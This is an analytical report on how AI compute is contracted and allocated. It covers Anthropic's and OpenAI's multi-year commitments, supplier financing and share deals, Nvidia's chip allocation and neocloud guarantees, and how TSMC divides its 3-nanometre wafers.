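The published totals for Anthropic differ because they cover different things. Kahn's October estimate of up to $750 billion added chip leases to the cloud contracts. The October prospectus left the overall total blank. The first amendment put it at $895.4 billion and the second at $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). The gap of roughly $150 billion between Kahn's figure and these totals does not come from new contracts signed in the week after Anthropic's first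 filing. AIStockWire's figure of $671.5 billion is lower partly because it leaves out data-centre leases. Tenants often resell leased space as cloud compute, so including both could count the same money twice.

Anthropic does not publish a single total for the part tied to TPUs. It expects to pay Google and other providers $125 billion to $150 billion for extra TPU capacity arriving between 2028 and 2031. It leaves this estimate out of its table of commitments, and the final amount depends on how much capacity the providers deliver, the price and how Anthropic deploys it. The Broadcom leases and the Google minimum are probably mostly for TPUs as well. If they were entirely for TPUs, the TPU part would exceed $400 billion, though some of these amounts may overlap.

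Anthropic has also reserved Amazon's Trainium chips. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* listed agreements for up to 5 gigawatts of new capacity from Amazon and 5 gigawatts of TPU capacity from Google and Broadcom. This capacity is still to be built, so the figures do not show how much is running.

Spending gives a rough idea of how much compute has arrived. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026 and $9.9 billion in the third quarter. The nine-month total of $18.8 billion is about 2% of the $900.9 billion it had signed for by November.

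Anthropic's bill will rise from a yearly rate of about $39 billion in the third quarter to $70.7 billion in the 12 months after September. It expects to incur $451.6 billion before the end of 2030 and nearly all of the remainder between 2031 and 2045. Only a small part of the headline total therefore affects a competitor planning to train a model in 2027, and much of the rest will pay for chips nobody has designed yet.

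### When money and shares change hands

A buyer can strengthen its claim on future supply by paying in advance, which gives the supplier cash to build the capacity. In return, the buyer usually gets a promised volume or an earlier place in the queue. It gets exclusive use of particular capacity only if the contract sets that capacity aside. The buyer may lose money if the supplier fails, and may forfeit what it has paid if it cancels.

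Much of the financing that Anthropic has disclosed comes from its suppliers. Broadcom agreed to accept up to $42 billion in notes, which are promises to pay later, instead of cash rent for its chips. The notes normally carry 9% interest, which Broadcom adds to the debt each quarter (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). If Anthropic pays $1 billion of rent this way, it owes about $1.09 billion a year later. Anthropic cannot take the financing as cash, so it cannot spend it on another company's chips.

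Google and Amazon have bought shares in Anthropic and promised more money on conditions:

- Google bought about $10 billion of shares under a March 2026 agreement and offered up to $20 billion more until the end of 2030. Access depends partly on Anthropic's revenue and on conditions in its compute agreements with certain other companies.
- Amazon bought about $5 billion of shares under an April agreement and offered up to $15 billion more. Anthropic can draw this in steps of $5 billion as it reaches milestones for compute capacity under its contracts with Amazon.

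Amazon rewards Anthropic with money for taking more of its compute. This gives Anthropic a reason to stay with Amazon, but does not require Amazon to turn away other developers. The shares carry almost no votes, and agreements normally limit Amazon to 12% of Anthropic and Google to 14.99%.

AMD offered OpenAI shares as a reward for buying its chips. In October 2025, the companies announced that OpenAI would deploy 6 gigawatts of AMD accelerators, starting with 1 gigawatt in the second half of 2026. In return, AMD gave OpenAI a warrant to buy up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each. OpenAI earns the right to buy them in stages, as it deploys more chips and AMD's share price rises.

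The last stage of the warrant requires an AMD share price of $600. At that price, all 160 million shares would be worth $96 billion, so the warrant works like a very large volume discount. If OpenAI stopped buying, it would lose the shares it had not yet earned. AMD stayed free to sell to others, and in February 2026 it announced a deal with Meta of the same size and with a similar warrant.

### OpenAI's chips, memory and data centres

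OpenAI's $730.4 billion in AIStockWire's tally is all contracts for cloud compute. About $300 billion is with Oracle and $250 billion with Microsoft. Amazon's contracts with OpenAI and Anthropic total $248 billion, and subtracting Anthropic's $110 billion leaves $138 billion for OpenAI. CoreWeave and the chip company Cerebras account for the remaining $42.4 billion.

OpenAI can partly cancel its contracts with CoreWeave and Cerebras, but public documents don't show whether it can cancel the other $688 billion. AIStockWire classed $441.7 billion of Anthropic's contracts as non-cancellable and another $218 billion as partly cancellable. On paper, OpenAI has reserved slightly more than Anthropic, but nobody outside the companies can tell how much of OpenAI's total is binding.

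OpenAI's best-known chip deals are separate from that total, and several began as letters of intent. A letter of intent records what two companies hope to agree on, but it normally doesn't commit either of them to buy or sell. It reserves capacity only if the supplier chooses to hold some back.

In September 2025, Nvidia and OpenAI announced a letter of intent for OpenAI to deploy at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems. Nvidia intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as each gigawatt was deployed. The companies never completed that plan. Instead, Nvidia committed $30 billion to OpenAI's February 2026 funding round, and the following month Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company was unlikely to invest the full $100 billion.

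Nvidia continued to support OpenAI's purchases in other ways, such as guaranteeing its leases in Ohio. Unlike an investment, which requires cash upfront, a guarantee costs Nvidia nothing unless OpenAI fails to pay.

OpenAI is also designing an accelerator with Broadcom. In a joint design, the developer specifies a chip for its own models and the partner helps turn the design into something a foundry can make. In October 2025, the companies announced plans to deploy 10 gigawatts of these accelerators between late 2026 and the end of 2029. They had agreements to develop and supply the chip, but had signed only a term sheet (an outline of a later contract) for the racks that would contain it.

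A chip designed for one developer is exclusive in that other developers cannot easily buy it. But designing a chip does not reserve the factory capacity to make it, so the chip must still compete with Nvidia's for that capacity.

In October 2025, Samsung and SK Hynix signed letters of intent with OpenAI to supply memory directly for its data centres. OpenAI projected that it would need up to 900,000 wafers a month, which press estimates at the time put at around 40% of the world's output of DRAM, the standard type of computer memory. A firm order of that size would have left less memory for every other buyer, but the letters did not oblige OpenAI to buy any.

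Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre programme, also began with plans far larger than its signed contracts. In January 2025, OpenAI, the Japanese investment company SoftBank, Oracle and the Abu Dhabi investment firm MGX said they planned to spend $500 billion on American data centres over four years. By September 2025, OpenAI and its partners had chosen sites for nearly 7 of the 10 gigawatts they wanted, including a campus in Abilene, Texas, where some Nvidia machines were already running. The programme's largest signed contract is with Oracle.

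| Partner | Announced | Agreed | Delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 10 gigawatts and up to $100 billion of investment | $30 billion of investment, and lease guarantees of up to $105 billion | First gigawatt planned for late 2026, and the Ohio campus from 2028 |
| AMD | 6 gigawatts | Supply deal with a warrant for up to 160 million shares | First gigawatt planned for late 2026 |
| Broadcom | 10 gigawatts of OpenAI's own accelerator | Development and supply agreements, and a term sheet for the racks | Planned from late 2026 to the end of 2029 |
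| Samsung and SK Hynix | Up to 900,000 memory wafers a month | Letters of intent | No public schedule |
| Oracle | 4.5 gigawatts for Stargate | About $300 billion | In stages, beyond the first machines in Abilene |

Adding these amounts together may count some capacity twice, because Oracle fills its data centres with chips from Nvidia and others, so a gigawatt in Oracle's row may also appear in Nvidia's. The announced total for the three chip deals alone was 26 gigawatts, far more than OpenAI had at the time. Its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, put its compute at about 1.9 gigawatts in 2025.

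### Developers that own much of their compute

Google needs no cloud contract to use its own TPUs in its own data centres, so its reservations are mainly orders for chips and parts. Meta also owns large data centres, but by November it had signed $65.2 billion of contracts for outside compute, the fourth-largest amount in AIStockWire's tally.

SpaceX owns the Colossus data centres, where it trains Grok, and rents part of them out. Willison (2026) quoted SpaceX's prospectus, which described training Grok 5 at one site while Anthropic used capacity across both. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month. Later agreements raised the planned monthly bill to $3.1 billion, so SpaceX was willing to rent a direct competitor a growing amount of compute during a shortage.

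Companies that own their compute, such as Google, Meta and SpaceX, can decide each year how much to keep and how much to rent out. OpenAI and Anthropic cannot take that compute away by signing contracts elsewhere, which limits how far either could shut these owners out. The owners are still exposed to shortages of chips, memory and power.

### Do the contracts shut out rivals?

No published term bars a supplier from serving a named rival of OpenAI or Anthropic. Amazon and Microsoft have each signed large contracts with both companies, even though Microsoft once had an exclusive right to host OpenAI. Google supplies Anthropic while running its own Gemini models.

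The public record is incomplete, however. Rijo's list of the 33 exhibits to Anthropic's October filing includes a chip lease and five financing agreements, but none of the main cloud contracts. Anthropic also blacked out large parts of the commercial agreements it did file. American securities rules allow this only for confidential information that is not material, which should make it hard to hide a promise important to Anthropic's competitive position. OpenAI has filed no prospectus, so there is no comparable check on it.

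Even without such a promise, a large contract can leave a small supplier with nothing to sell to others. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding it Up*, compared the yearly value of Anthropic's commitments with each supplier's revenue. The commitment to Nscale was about 23 times its revenue. The figure was 63% for SpaceX and 39% for the internet company Akamai, which has a seven-year, $11.6 billion contract. For Google, Microsoft and Amazon, the figures were 4.1%, 2.1% and 1.5%.

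So Anthropic may take most of what a young neocloud can build for several years, and other developers would have to look elsewhere. But Anthropic buys only a small part of what the hyperscalers sell. The hyperscalers' revenue overstates how much capacity they have left for other AI developers, because it includes sales from advertising, shopping and software. Even so, these figures are hard to reconcile with a plan to buy up the market.

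The evidence on Anthropic's motives also suggests that it reserved compute to meet its own needs. In its prospectus, the company said that customers consistently wanted more than its compute could provide and that it had underestimated its needs in the past. A company selling shares has an interest in describing strong demand, but Anthropic's behaviour supports the claim. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reported that in the third quarter of 2026 the company used $5.0 billion of compute under short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than its multi-year ones. Anthropic would not have needed to pay extra for more compute if it had been hoarding it.

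The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* likewise described Anthropic scrambling to meet unexpected demand for its coding and office products. Chief executive Dario Amodei had said in December 2025 that the company planned its purchases around a low-growth scenario, close to the worst tenth of outcomes, so that it could still pay for them if demand fell short.

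Under Salop and Scheffman's looser test, a company is overbuying if the last unit it buys earns less than its price. Between the second and third quarters, Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure rose by $4.3 billion and its revenue by $5.4 billion. That is about $1.26 of extra revenue for each extra dollar spent, so by this measure Anthropic was not overbuying. The comparison is crude because much of the compute went into research for later models and some of the revenue growth might have happened without the extra spending. It also cannot show whether the contracts for the 2030s will prove excessive.

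Anthropic warns in its prospectus that it could itself be denied compute, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft compete with it and could "prioritize their own compute needs" (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). These companies may also learn about Anthropic's plans from the compute it orders. Anthropic uses Trainium, TPUs and GPUs from Nvidia and AMD partly to reduce its dependence on any one supplier.

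The clearest exclusive term in any of these deals protects the chip designer Nvidia, whose guarantee in Ohio keeps most rival accelerators out of OpenAI's buildings. OpenAI is not known to have received any promise that Nvidia would sell fewer chips to Anthropic, Google or Meta.

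## Does Nvidia spread its chips among many buyers on purpose?

Nvidia deliberately helps smaller cloud companies buy its chips. It invests in them, guarantees some of their rent and promises to pay for compute they cannot sell. It is much less clear whether Nvidia holds chips back from its largest customers to supply the smaller ones. The largest customers may have had nowhere to plug in more chips.

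### How a buyer gets chips

Nvidia does not publish its allocation rules. On an earnings call in February 2024, Huang said that the company tried to allocate fairly and saw no point in allocating chips to a data centre that wasn't ready for them.

Nvidia's rules for neoclouds now seem to be stricter. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a report by The Information that a neocloud must tell Nvidia who its customers are and how much capacity each one needs before getting GPUs. Nvidia can take the chips back if the data centre falls behind schedule. Nvidia declined to comment on the report.

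Few customers have a binding long-term claim on Nvidia's chips. In its filing for the quarter to 26 July, Nvidia (2026) reported $3.2 billion in revenue still to come from contracts longer than a year, about 3% of that quarter's sales. This figure excludes orders for delivery within a year. Customers may share much longer-range forecasts, but Nvidia can largely decide again each year how to divide its chips among them.

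Nvidia took in $15.6 billion in advance payments from customers in the first half of its fiscal 2027, twice as much as a year before. Nvidia does not disclose whether paying early moves a customer up the queue.

Nvidia sells directly to some cloud companies and AI developers, while others buy through distributors or server makers. Payment is generally due shortly after delivery, but Nvidia sometimes gives customers with strong credit ratings between 90 days and a year to pay for large data centres. This helps the biggest buyers most, because they can start earning money from the chips before paying for them.

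Many of the newest checks on neoclouds concern China. On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department announced that data centres abroad would need a licence to supply more than a set amount of advanced computing to companies based in China. Nvidia had already told its cloud partners to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese firms (Stan, *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports*, 2026). Some sellers of Nvidia's chips then refused to supply neoclouds that rented any capacity to Chinese firms (Stan, *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*, 2026). At the end of the month, Nvidia began requiring non-US cloud companies to prove where their rented-out GPUs were, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers*.

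Nvidia may want the customer lists mainly to comply with export controls, but it can also learn from them which developers will use the chips each neocloud orders. It would need that information to spread its chips among developers, rather than just among cloud companies.

### Who decides

Huang has always closely watched how Nvidia divides its chips among cloud companies, according to The Information's *Unpacking the Mystery of Getting Chip Allocation From Nvidia*. Buyers have treated the allocation as his decision. In 2024, Oracle co-founder Larry Ellison told investors that he and Elon Musk had begged Huang for GPUs over dinner.

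On 12 November 2026, Nvidia announced that Huang had resigned and that Colette Kress, its chief financial officer, would also serve as interim chief executive. The board reinstated Huang 11 days later, and he is again in charge of allocation. His absence was too short to tell whether Nvidia would divide its chips differently without him.

Huang has been under closer supervision since he returned. The board is continuing an investigation it opened after reports that a foreign intelligence effort had targeted him. Nvidia has also set up a board committee on national security and export controls and is looking for a chief compliance officer. These changes could limit Huang's discretion over sales abroad, but they leave him free to choose between two American buyers.

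### What Nvidia does for smaller buyers

CoreWeave is the best-known beneficiary. It was among the first companies to offer Nvidia's H100. Nvidia invested $100 million in it in 2023, when much larger cloud companies were waiting for H100s. In September 2025 Nvidia agreed that, until April 2032, it would buy any capacity CoreWeave could not sell. The companies put the agreement's initial value at $6.3 billion.

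Nvidia has since made similar promises to other neoclouds, totaling $36 billion by July 2026. Under these agreements, a neocloud buys Nvidia's equipment and Nvidia commits to rent the resulting compute. The neocloud can withdraw the compute at any time and rent it to someone else for more.

Suppose Nvidia promises a neocloud $100 million a year for a block of compute. If a developer offers $120 million, the neocloud sells to the developer and Nvidia owes nothing. If nobody else wants the block, Nvidia pays the $100 million. This gives the neocloud a minimum income to show its lenders, and Nvidia may get a share of the revenue if business goes well.

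Nvidia supports smaller buyers in several other ways:

- It guarantees some neoclouds' data-centre leases, up to a total of $3.5 billion. The neoclouds have set aside $712 million to cover part of that risk.
- It has signed about $20 billion of leases on data centres that it expects to hand over to other companies. It can presumably choose which customers get those buildings.
- It buys shares in customers, including CoreWeave, Nebius, OpenAI and Anthropic. It spent $42.4 billion on shares of all kinds in the first half of fiscal 2027, compared with $1.2 billion a year earlier.

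Shilov reported that Nvidia's commitments to suppliers and customers had reached $540 billion by November. Subtracting the $390 billion for supply leaves about $150 billion.

The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds* compared Nvidia to a central bank for companies that widen its market beyond the tech giants. But the $170 billion probably includes the guarantee of up to $105 billion for OpenAI's leases in Ohio. The neocloud agreements, neocloud lease guarantees and leases for other companies in Nvidia's August filing total only about $60 billion.

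The Ohio guarantee is 30 times as large as all of Nvidia's lease guarantees for neoclouds combined. Nvidia can also choose to support another 3.8 gigawatts at the same campus. Avoiding dependence on a few buyers is probably not Nvidia's only aim, since most of its guarantees by value support one of the largest AI developers.

Nvidia has also become choosier about neoclouds. Faisal reported that up to $32 billion of Nvidia's promised purchases from them would take effect only if the neocloud obtained financing, installed the equipment and won Nvidia's approval. Kress told investors in November that the company would be "disciplined and selective in our support".

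### Where the chips have gone

Nvidia reports its data-centre revenue in two groups, hyperscalers and everyone else, with the second including neoclouds, industrial companies and other businesses. The table uses Nvidia's published figures for the quarters up to July 2026. The October figures come from secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's results.

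| Quarter ending | Hyperscalers | Everyone else | Everyone else's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | $10.9 billion | $11.6 billion | 52% |
| October 2025 | $35.1 billion | $16.1 billion | 31% |
| January 2026 | $42.2 billion | $20.1 billion | 32% |
| April 2026 | $43.1 billion | $32.2 billion | 43% |
| July 2026 | $48.7 billion | $40.3 billion | 45% |
| October 2026 | $60.1 billion | $47.5 billion | 44% |

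The best evidence in these figures that Nvidia spreads its chips on purpose comes from the first half of 2026. Between the January and July quarters, sales to hyperscalers rose by 15%, while sales to everyone else doubled. Nvidia had a waiting list at the time, so it could have chosen this result.

But the longer record does not show a steady policy of spreading chips among buyers, and if Nvidia was trying to keep hyperscalers' share down the whole time, it did not succeed. The share going to smaller buyers fell from 52% to 31% between early 2024 and late 2025, even though Nvidia was already investing in neoclouds. That share has not returned to its earlier level, and in the October quarter hyperscalers' purchases again grew faster than everyone else's.

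Demand also broadened without Nvidia's help. When Nvidia reported its July-quarter results, Huang said that a year earlier "one lab alone was driving the buildout", but that several leading developers were now expanding at once. When more buyers have money and finished buildings, sales will spread out even if Nvidia treats every order alike.

### Does Nvidia depend on fewer customers?

American companies must disclose customers that account for at least 10% of their revenue. Nvidia does not name these customers, but it reports each one's share of its revenue and of the money customers owe it.

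| What Nvidia measured | Direct customers of 10% or more | Combined share |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, six months to July 2025 | 20%, 15% | 35% |
| Revenue, six months to July 2026 | 16%, 15%, 13% | 44% |
| Revenue, quarter to July 2025 | 23%, 16% | 39% |
| Revenue, quarter to July 2026 | 16% | 16% |
| Money owed, January 2026 | 25%, 18%, 13% | 56% |
| Money owed, July 2026 | 22%, 14%, 13%, 11%, 10% | 70% |

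The Information's *Nvidia’s Growing Dependence On a Few Big Customers* described Nvidia's sales as increasingly dependent on a handful of buyers, some of which might cut back. It argued that this gave Huang a very good reason to invest in neoclouds and AI companies. The half-year revenue figures and the money owed support the claim that this dependence is growing.

The quarterly revenue figures suggest the opposite, with only one customer reaching 10% in the quarter to July 2026, compared with two a year earlier. If both the quarterly and half-year figures are right, at least two customers fell from over 15% of revenue in the first quarter to under 10% in the second. Shares that change this quickly are a poor measure of lasting dependence.

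The money customers owe Nvidia is also a poor guide to how much each one buys, because Nvidia gives some large customers with good credit longer to pay. A customer that takes a year to pay accounts for more of the money owed than one that buys just as much and pays at once.

A bigger problem is that a direct customer may not be the company that uses the chips, as Fortune (2025) pointed out. Many are server makers. Customers based in Taiwan accounted for 28% of Nvidia's revenue in the July 2026 quarter, but Nvidia estimated that 76% of its data-centre sales to Taiwanese customers in fiscal 2026 were for users in the United States and Europe. If three server makers each bought 15% of Nvidia's chips and built machines only for Microsoft, the filing would list three customers even though one company was getting all those chips. It's also possible that a server maker with 16% supplies fifty companies.

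The hyperscalers' share of data-centre revenue is therefore a more useful measure. It was 56% in the October 2026 quarter, down from 69% a year earlier. Nvidia became less dependent on these few companies, several of which design their own accelerators, but they still accounted for more than half of its data-centre revenue.

Selling to smaller customers carries a different risk, because many neoclouds lack the large cash reserves of Nvidia's biggest customers. Dave Novosel, an analyst at the credit research firm Gimme Credit, told Fortune in 2025 that Nvidia's reliance on a few customers was a significant risk, but that the biggest ones had plenty of cash. The Information's *Neocloud Shakeout Looms, and Nvidia Has a Lot to Lose* questioned how many neoclouds the market could support, given their growing debt. In the second half of November, CoreWeave's shares fell by about 20% and Nebius's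 by about 27%.

### What Nvidia gains from having many customers

A customer that buys 60% of a company's output can do more damage by leaving than one that buys 20%, but only if the company would have trouble replacing it. During a shortage, companies on the waiting list will buy whatever chips a departing customer leaves, at full price, so Nvidia loses nothing whether it has to resell 20% of its output or 60%.

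In a glut, Nvidia has to cut its price to find new buyers. Say units normally sell for $10, and Nvidia can resell 20 at 10% off but has to offer 30% off to resell 60. Losing a customer that buys 20 units then costs Nvidia $20, while losing one that buys 60 costs $180, which is nine times as much for three times the units.

Much of this difference comes from the deeper discount. If Nvidia could resell any number of units at 10% off, losing the large customer would cost $60, the same as losing three small ones. In that case, if every customer were equally likely to leave, spreading the chips would make large losses rarer but would not reduce the average loss.

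In a glut, the large customer could get a discount just by threatening to leave, because Nvidia would be better off giving it almost $3 off every unit than losing it. A customer buying 20 units could get at most $1 off each. Three such customers bargaining separately would cost Nvidia up to $60, compared with up to $180 for the single large one. Spreading the chips would reduce this buyer power and could save Nvidia up to $120.

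Spreading its chips among many buyers costs Nvidia little during a shortage, because the smaller customers pay the same $10. Nvidia would therefore do best to find those customers before the shortage ends. Once there is a glut, it will have to compete for customers, and buyers will be desperate for fewer of its chips.

Selling to three customers would not protect Nvidia if they all cut their orders at once, for example because investors lost confidence in AI. Nvidia would still have 60 units to resell. If it had attracted the smaller customers with guarantees, it would also have to pay out during the glut. If those payments came to more than $120, Nvidia would have been better off selling to the large customer at a discount.

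The new limits on Chinese firms are a small test of what happens when customers disappear. Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies estimated that the rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion the following year. But Kress repeated the company's growth forecast two weeks after the government announced the rule, which suggests that Nvidia expects other buyers to take most of those chips. In the rental market, however, neoclouds put thousands of B300 GPUs intended for Chinese customers up for resale, and the hourly rent for a B300 fell by about 7% in a month, to $7.19.

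### Four reasons to support smaller buyers

If Nvidia mainly wants to avoid buyer power, we would expect it to limit its largest customers even when they have the money and buildings to use more chips. We would also expect it to try hardest during a shortage, when spreading chips among buyers costs it little. The timing of its support for neoclouds fits this motive, since that support grew quickly in 2026 and $30 billion of Nvidia's $36 billion in revenue guarantees covers fiscal 2029 and later, when the shortage may have eased. However, Nvidia's longer payment terms for customers with strong credit do not fit the motive, because they make it easier for the largest customers to buy more.

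Another possible aim is to slow the spread of custom chips. If so, Nvidia would probably favour buyers that have no accelerators of their own, or ask for exclusivity in return for its help. It did ask for exclusivity in Ohio, but there is little sign that it punishes companies for designing chips. By mid-November, its newest system, Vera Rubin, was shipping to Google, which makes the TPU, as well as to the cloud companies Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave and Nebius. Amazon, which also designs its own chips, was not among them, but it may just have been due to receive its systems later.

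Punishing Google by limiting its supply of GPUs could easily backfire. Google Cloud rents out Nvidia GPUs to customers that prefer them, and if it ran short, it could offer those customers TPUs instead. Nvidia has more to gain from keeping other clouds well supplied with its chips.

Nvidia may also be sending chips wherever they can start work soonest. It would then allocate them regardless of the buyer's size and take them away from late projects, as it reportedly does when neoclouds fall behind. The split between large and small customers would change from quarter to quarter as data centers became ready. This explanation fits the uneven revenue figures and what Huang said in 2024. It could also account for Nvidia helping neoclouds get data centers, since hyperscalers can pay for their own.

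Suppose a hyperscaler and a neocloud both have finished buildings and want the same chips. If Nvidia cared only about speed, it would have no preference between them, but if it feared buyer power, it would choose the neocloud. No public evidence shows which buyer Nvidia has chosen in this situation.

Finally, Nvidia may be paying to create demand. Critics often describe its investments as circular, because the money comes back when the customer buys chips. The investments make more sense as a way to secure sales in fiscal 2029 and later than in 2026, when Nvidia could not fill the orders it already had. Most of the revenue guarantees cover that later period, when OpenAI's Ohio buildings should also start to open.

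The $105 billion guarantee for OpenAI is better evidence that Nvidia is trying to create demand than that it is worried about buyer power, because a company with that worry would hesitate to support a very large customer. However, the guarantee also lets OpenAI use Nvidia's chips without renting them from a hyperscaler.

The most likely explanation combines these motives. Who gets chips in a given quarter probably depends largely on whose data centres are ready. Nvidia's wish to have more customers after the shortage best explains its investments and guarantees, and competition from custom chips explains the exclusive terms in Ohio. None of this requires Nvidia to turn away a hyperscaler that is ready to install more chips.

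### Did investing in OpenAI affect other customers?

In September 2025, Nvidia announced a plan to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, which gave other customers reason to worry that OpenAI would get chips first. An Nvidia spokesperson promised that the company's investments would not "impact supply to our other customers" and that every customer would remain a top priority, whether or not Nvidia owned shares in it (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia promises its $100 billion OpenAI deal won't impact GPU supply*).

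Nvidia's later sales are consistent with the promise. Between the October quarters of 2025 and 2026, sales to hyperscalers rose by 71% and sales to everyone else almost tripled. Google, Microsoft and Oracle got Vera Rubin early, as did CoreWeave and Nebius, in which Nvidia owns shares.

But rising sales do not show that nobody had to wait longer. A customer whose deliveries doubled might have received even more if Nvidia had not invested in OpenAI. Checking the promise would require comparing delivery times between customers Nvidia has invested in and other customers that ordered the same product on the same day, and Nvidia does not publish this information.

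OpenAI has also been an incomplete test, because Nvidia invested far less in it than planned. The Ohio campus will be a better test, since Nvidia will lose money if OpenAI cannot pay its rent there. If chips are still scarce in 2028, Nvidia will have a financial reason to give OpenAI enough of them to earn that rent.

### From many clouds to few developers

Selling to more cloud companies does not necessarily get Nvidia's chips to more AI developers. Microsoft accounted for 62% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2024, so much of the capacity that Nvidia had helped a small company build went to one of the largest companies. Similarly, Anthropic's commitment to Nscale is many times Nscale's revenue. If Nvidia sends 20 units to a neocloud instead of a hyperscaler, the leading developer may still rent all 20 from the neocloud.

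Selling to many cloud companies may protect Nvidia even if they all rent to the same developer, because Nvidia negotiates prices with the cloud companies. The protection is weaker if every neocloud comes to depend on that developer. A developer that rented from ten neoclouds could threaten to move to TPUs, and Nvidia would then risk losing ten customers at once.

Nvidia already limits how much of a neocloud's business can come from Chinese firms, and it now reportedly asks neoclouds to name their customers before it allocates chips. It could use that information to refuse chips to a neocloud that planned to rent most of its capacity to OpenAI or Anthropic, but there is no public sign that it has ever done so.

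## How do TSMC and the memory makers divide their capacity?

TSMC and the three memory makers limit how many chips Nvidia can build and divide among its customers. These suppliers allocate their capacity months or years before a developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic can use the finished accelerators, and they deal mostly with chip designers rather than developers.

### AI chips push phones aside

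The scarcest wafers of 2026 come from TSMC's 3-nanometre process, a name that refers to a generation of manufacturing rather than the size of any part. When TSMC began selling these wafers in 2023, most went into phones and PCs. Apple used them for iPhone and Mac processors, and Qualcomm, MediaTek and Intel also bought them.

AI accelerators mostly used the process generation before 3 nanometres. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) describes how the main accelerator families then all moved to 3 nanometres at about the same time. Nvidia moved with its Rubin GPUs, Google with its seventh-generation TPU and Amazon with Trainium3, while AMD had already moved. Nvidia's latest server processors and network switches also need 3-nanometre wafers. TSMC was not ready because its yearly investment did not pass its earlier peak until 2025.

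In March 2026, Chiam and colleagues estimated that AI would take just under 60% of TSMC's 3-nanometre output that year and 86% in 2027, leaving 14% for everything else, mainly phones and PCs. The AI figures include the processors and network chips that go with the accelerators.

Part of that fall was planned, since phone makers were already going to move their newest chips to TSMC's 2-nanometre process. But the shortage is probably speeding up the move, and companies that keep phone or PC chips on the older process are unlikely to get all the wafers they want.

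TSMC must build more cleanrooms, the dust-free halls that house its machines, before it can install enough machines to end the shortage, and that takes years. Chiam and colleagues expected it to run its 3-nanometre lines at more than 100% of their rated capacity in the second half of 2026, partly by moving some steps to other factories. Even so, they thought it would fall short of demand for two years. Until supply catches up, a customer can get many more wafers only if another gets fewer.

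Phone chips were due to use about 437,000 of these wafers in 2026. If TSMC moved a quarter of them to AI, it could make roughly 700,000 more Rubin GPUs or 1.5 million more TPUs, provided there was enough memory and packaging.

### How TSMC chooses between customers

TSMC does not publish a formula for dividing its wafers. It starts from customers' forecasts, which it also uses to decide how many factories to build. During a shortage, those forecasts become less reliable, because a customer that needs 100 wafers may ask for 125 if it expects to receive only 80% of its order. If every customer does this, TSMC may build for demand that doesn't exist.

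TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told investors in January 2026 that he was "very nervous" about that year's investment budget of $52 billion to $56 billion. He had spent months talking to the company's customers, and to the cloud companies that buy from them, to check that the demand was real.

TSMC has good reason to be careful about building new factories. Suppose a factory costs 100 and earns 40 a year when it is full. If demand disappears after two years, TSMC has lost 20. If it waits a year to be sure of demand, it gives up some profit but keeps most of its customers, because they have few other suppliers. Its customers would lose much more from the delay than TSMC would, so they want it to build sooner than it would choose to.

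Customers can make their forecasts more believable by paying in advance. During the chip shortage of 2021 and 2022, TSMC took large deposits to reserve capacity. Customers' long-term contracts with their own buyers also help. Chiam and colleagues list AI developers' multi-year compute commitments among the reasons TSMC favours AI orders. A contract between Anthropic and Google can therefore help Google get wafers, even though TSMC is not a party to it.

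Long relationships matter because a designer has to fit its chip to one manufacturer's process, which takes years of joint work. A new customer can't simply buy production capacity, even with plenty of cash. Kevin Zhang, TSMC's deputy co-chief operating officer, said in Nvidia's November 2026 supply announcement that working closely with Nvidia let the two companies plan for future technology and prepare manufacturing.

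TSMC also uses price, though much less than it could. According to Bajarin's *Masters of the Supply Chain* (2026), an analysis for the research firm Creative Strategies, TSMC has moved from charging its costs plus a margin to charging for the value of its wafers. But its prices are still far below that value. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts a 3-nanometre wafer at about $20,000, and by Chiam and colleagues' figures, one wafer makes about six Rubin GPUs. In August, Nvidia valued 1.5 million GPUs, with the equipment around them, at $150 billion to $200 billion, or at least $100,000 each. Each $20,000 wafer therefore supports more than $600,000 of Nvidia's sales.

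Even with its many other costs, Nvidia could pay several times the current price for another wafer and still make money, if it had the memory and packaging to use it. TSMC is therefore choosing between customers rather than selling to the highest bidder, probably partly because it wants to keep them after the shortage. Sharp price rises would encourage them to try Samsung or Intel, its only competitors in advanced manufacturing. Tesla is already having two of its AI chips made by both Samsung and TSMC, and Samsung's foundry has won some of Nvidia's data-centre work.

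### Does TSMC limit any customer's share?

TSMC's annual reports show no sign that it limits large customers to a low share of its sales to avoid depending on them. Its largest customer, which analysts take to be Apple, provided 25% of revenue in 2023 and 22% in 2024.

Apple's experience since then is a test of whether TSMC protects old customers. In January 2026, Tim Cook told investors that Apple could not meet demand for iPhones because it could not get enough of its advanced processors. He said the supply chain was less flexible than usual, partly because Apple's own demand had risen. Apple had apparently ordered too few chips and could not get more at short notice. This suggests that AI orders had used up the spare capacity Apple might once have relied on, but not that TSMC took away wafers it had promised Apple.

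Apple also did better than most phone and PC makers. In March, Bajarin said Apple was getting supply that its competitors could not obtain at any price. Its size and reliability as a customer evidently gave it some protection, while phone and PC makers as a whole lost some of their share of supply to AI.

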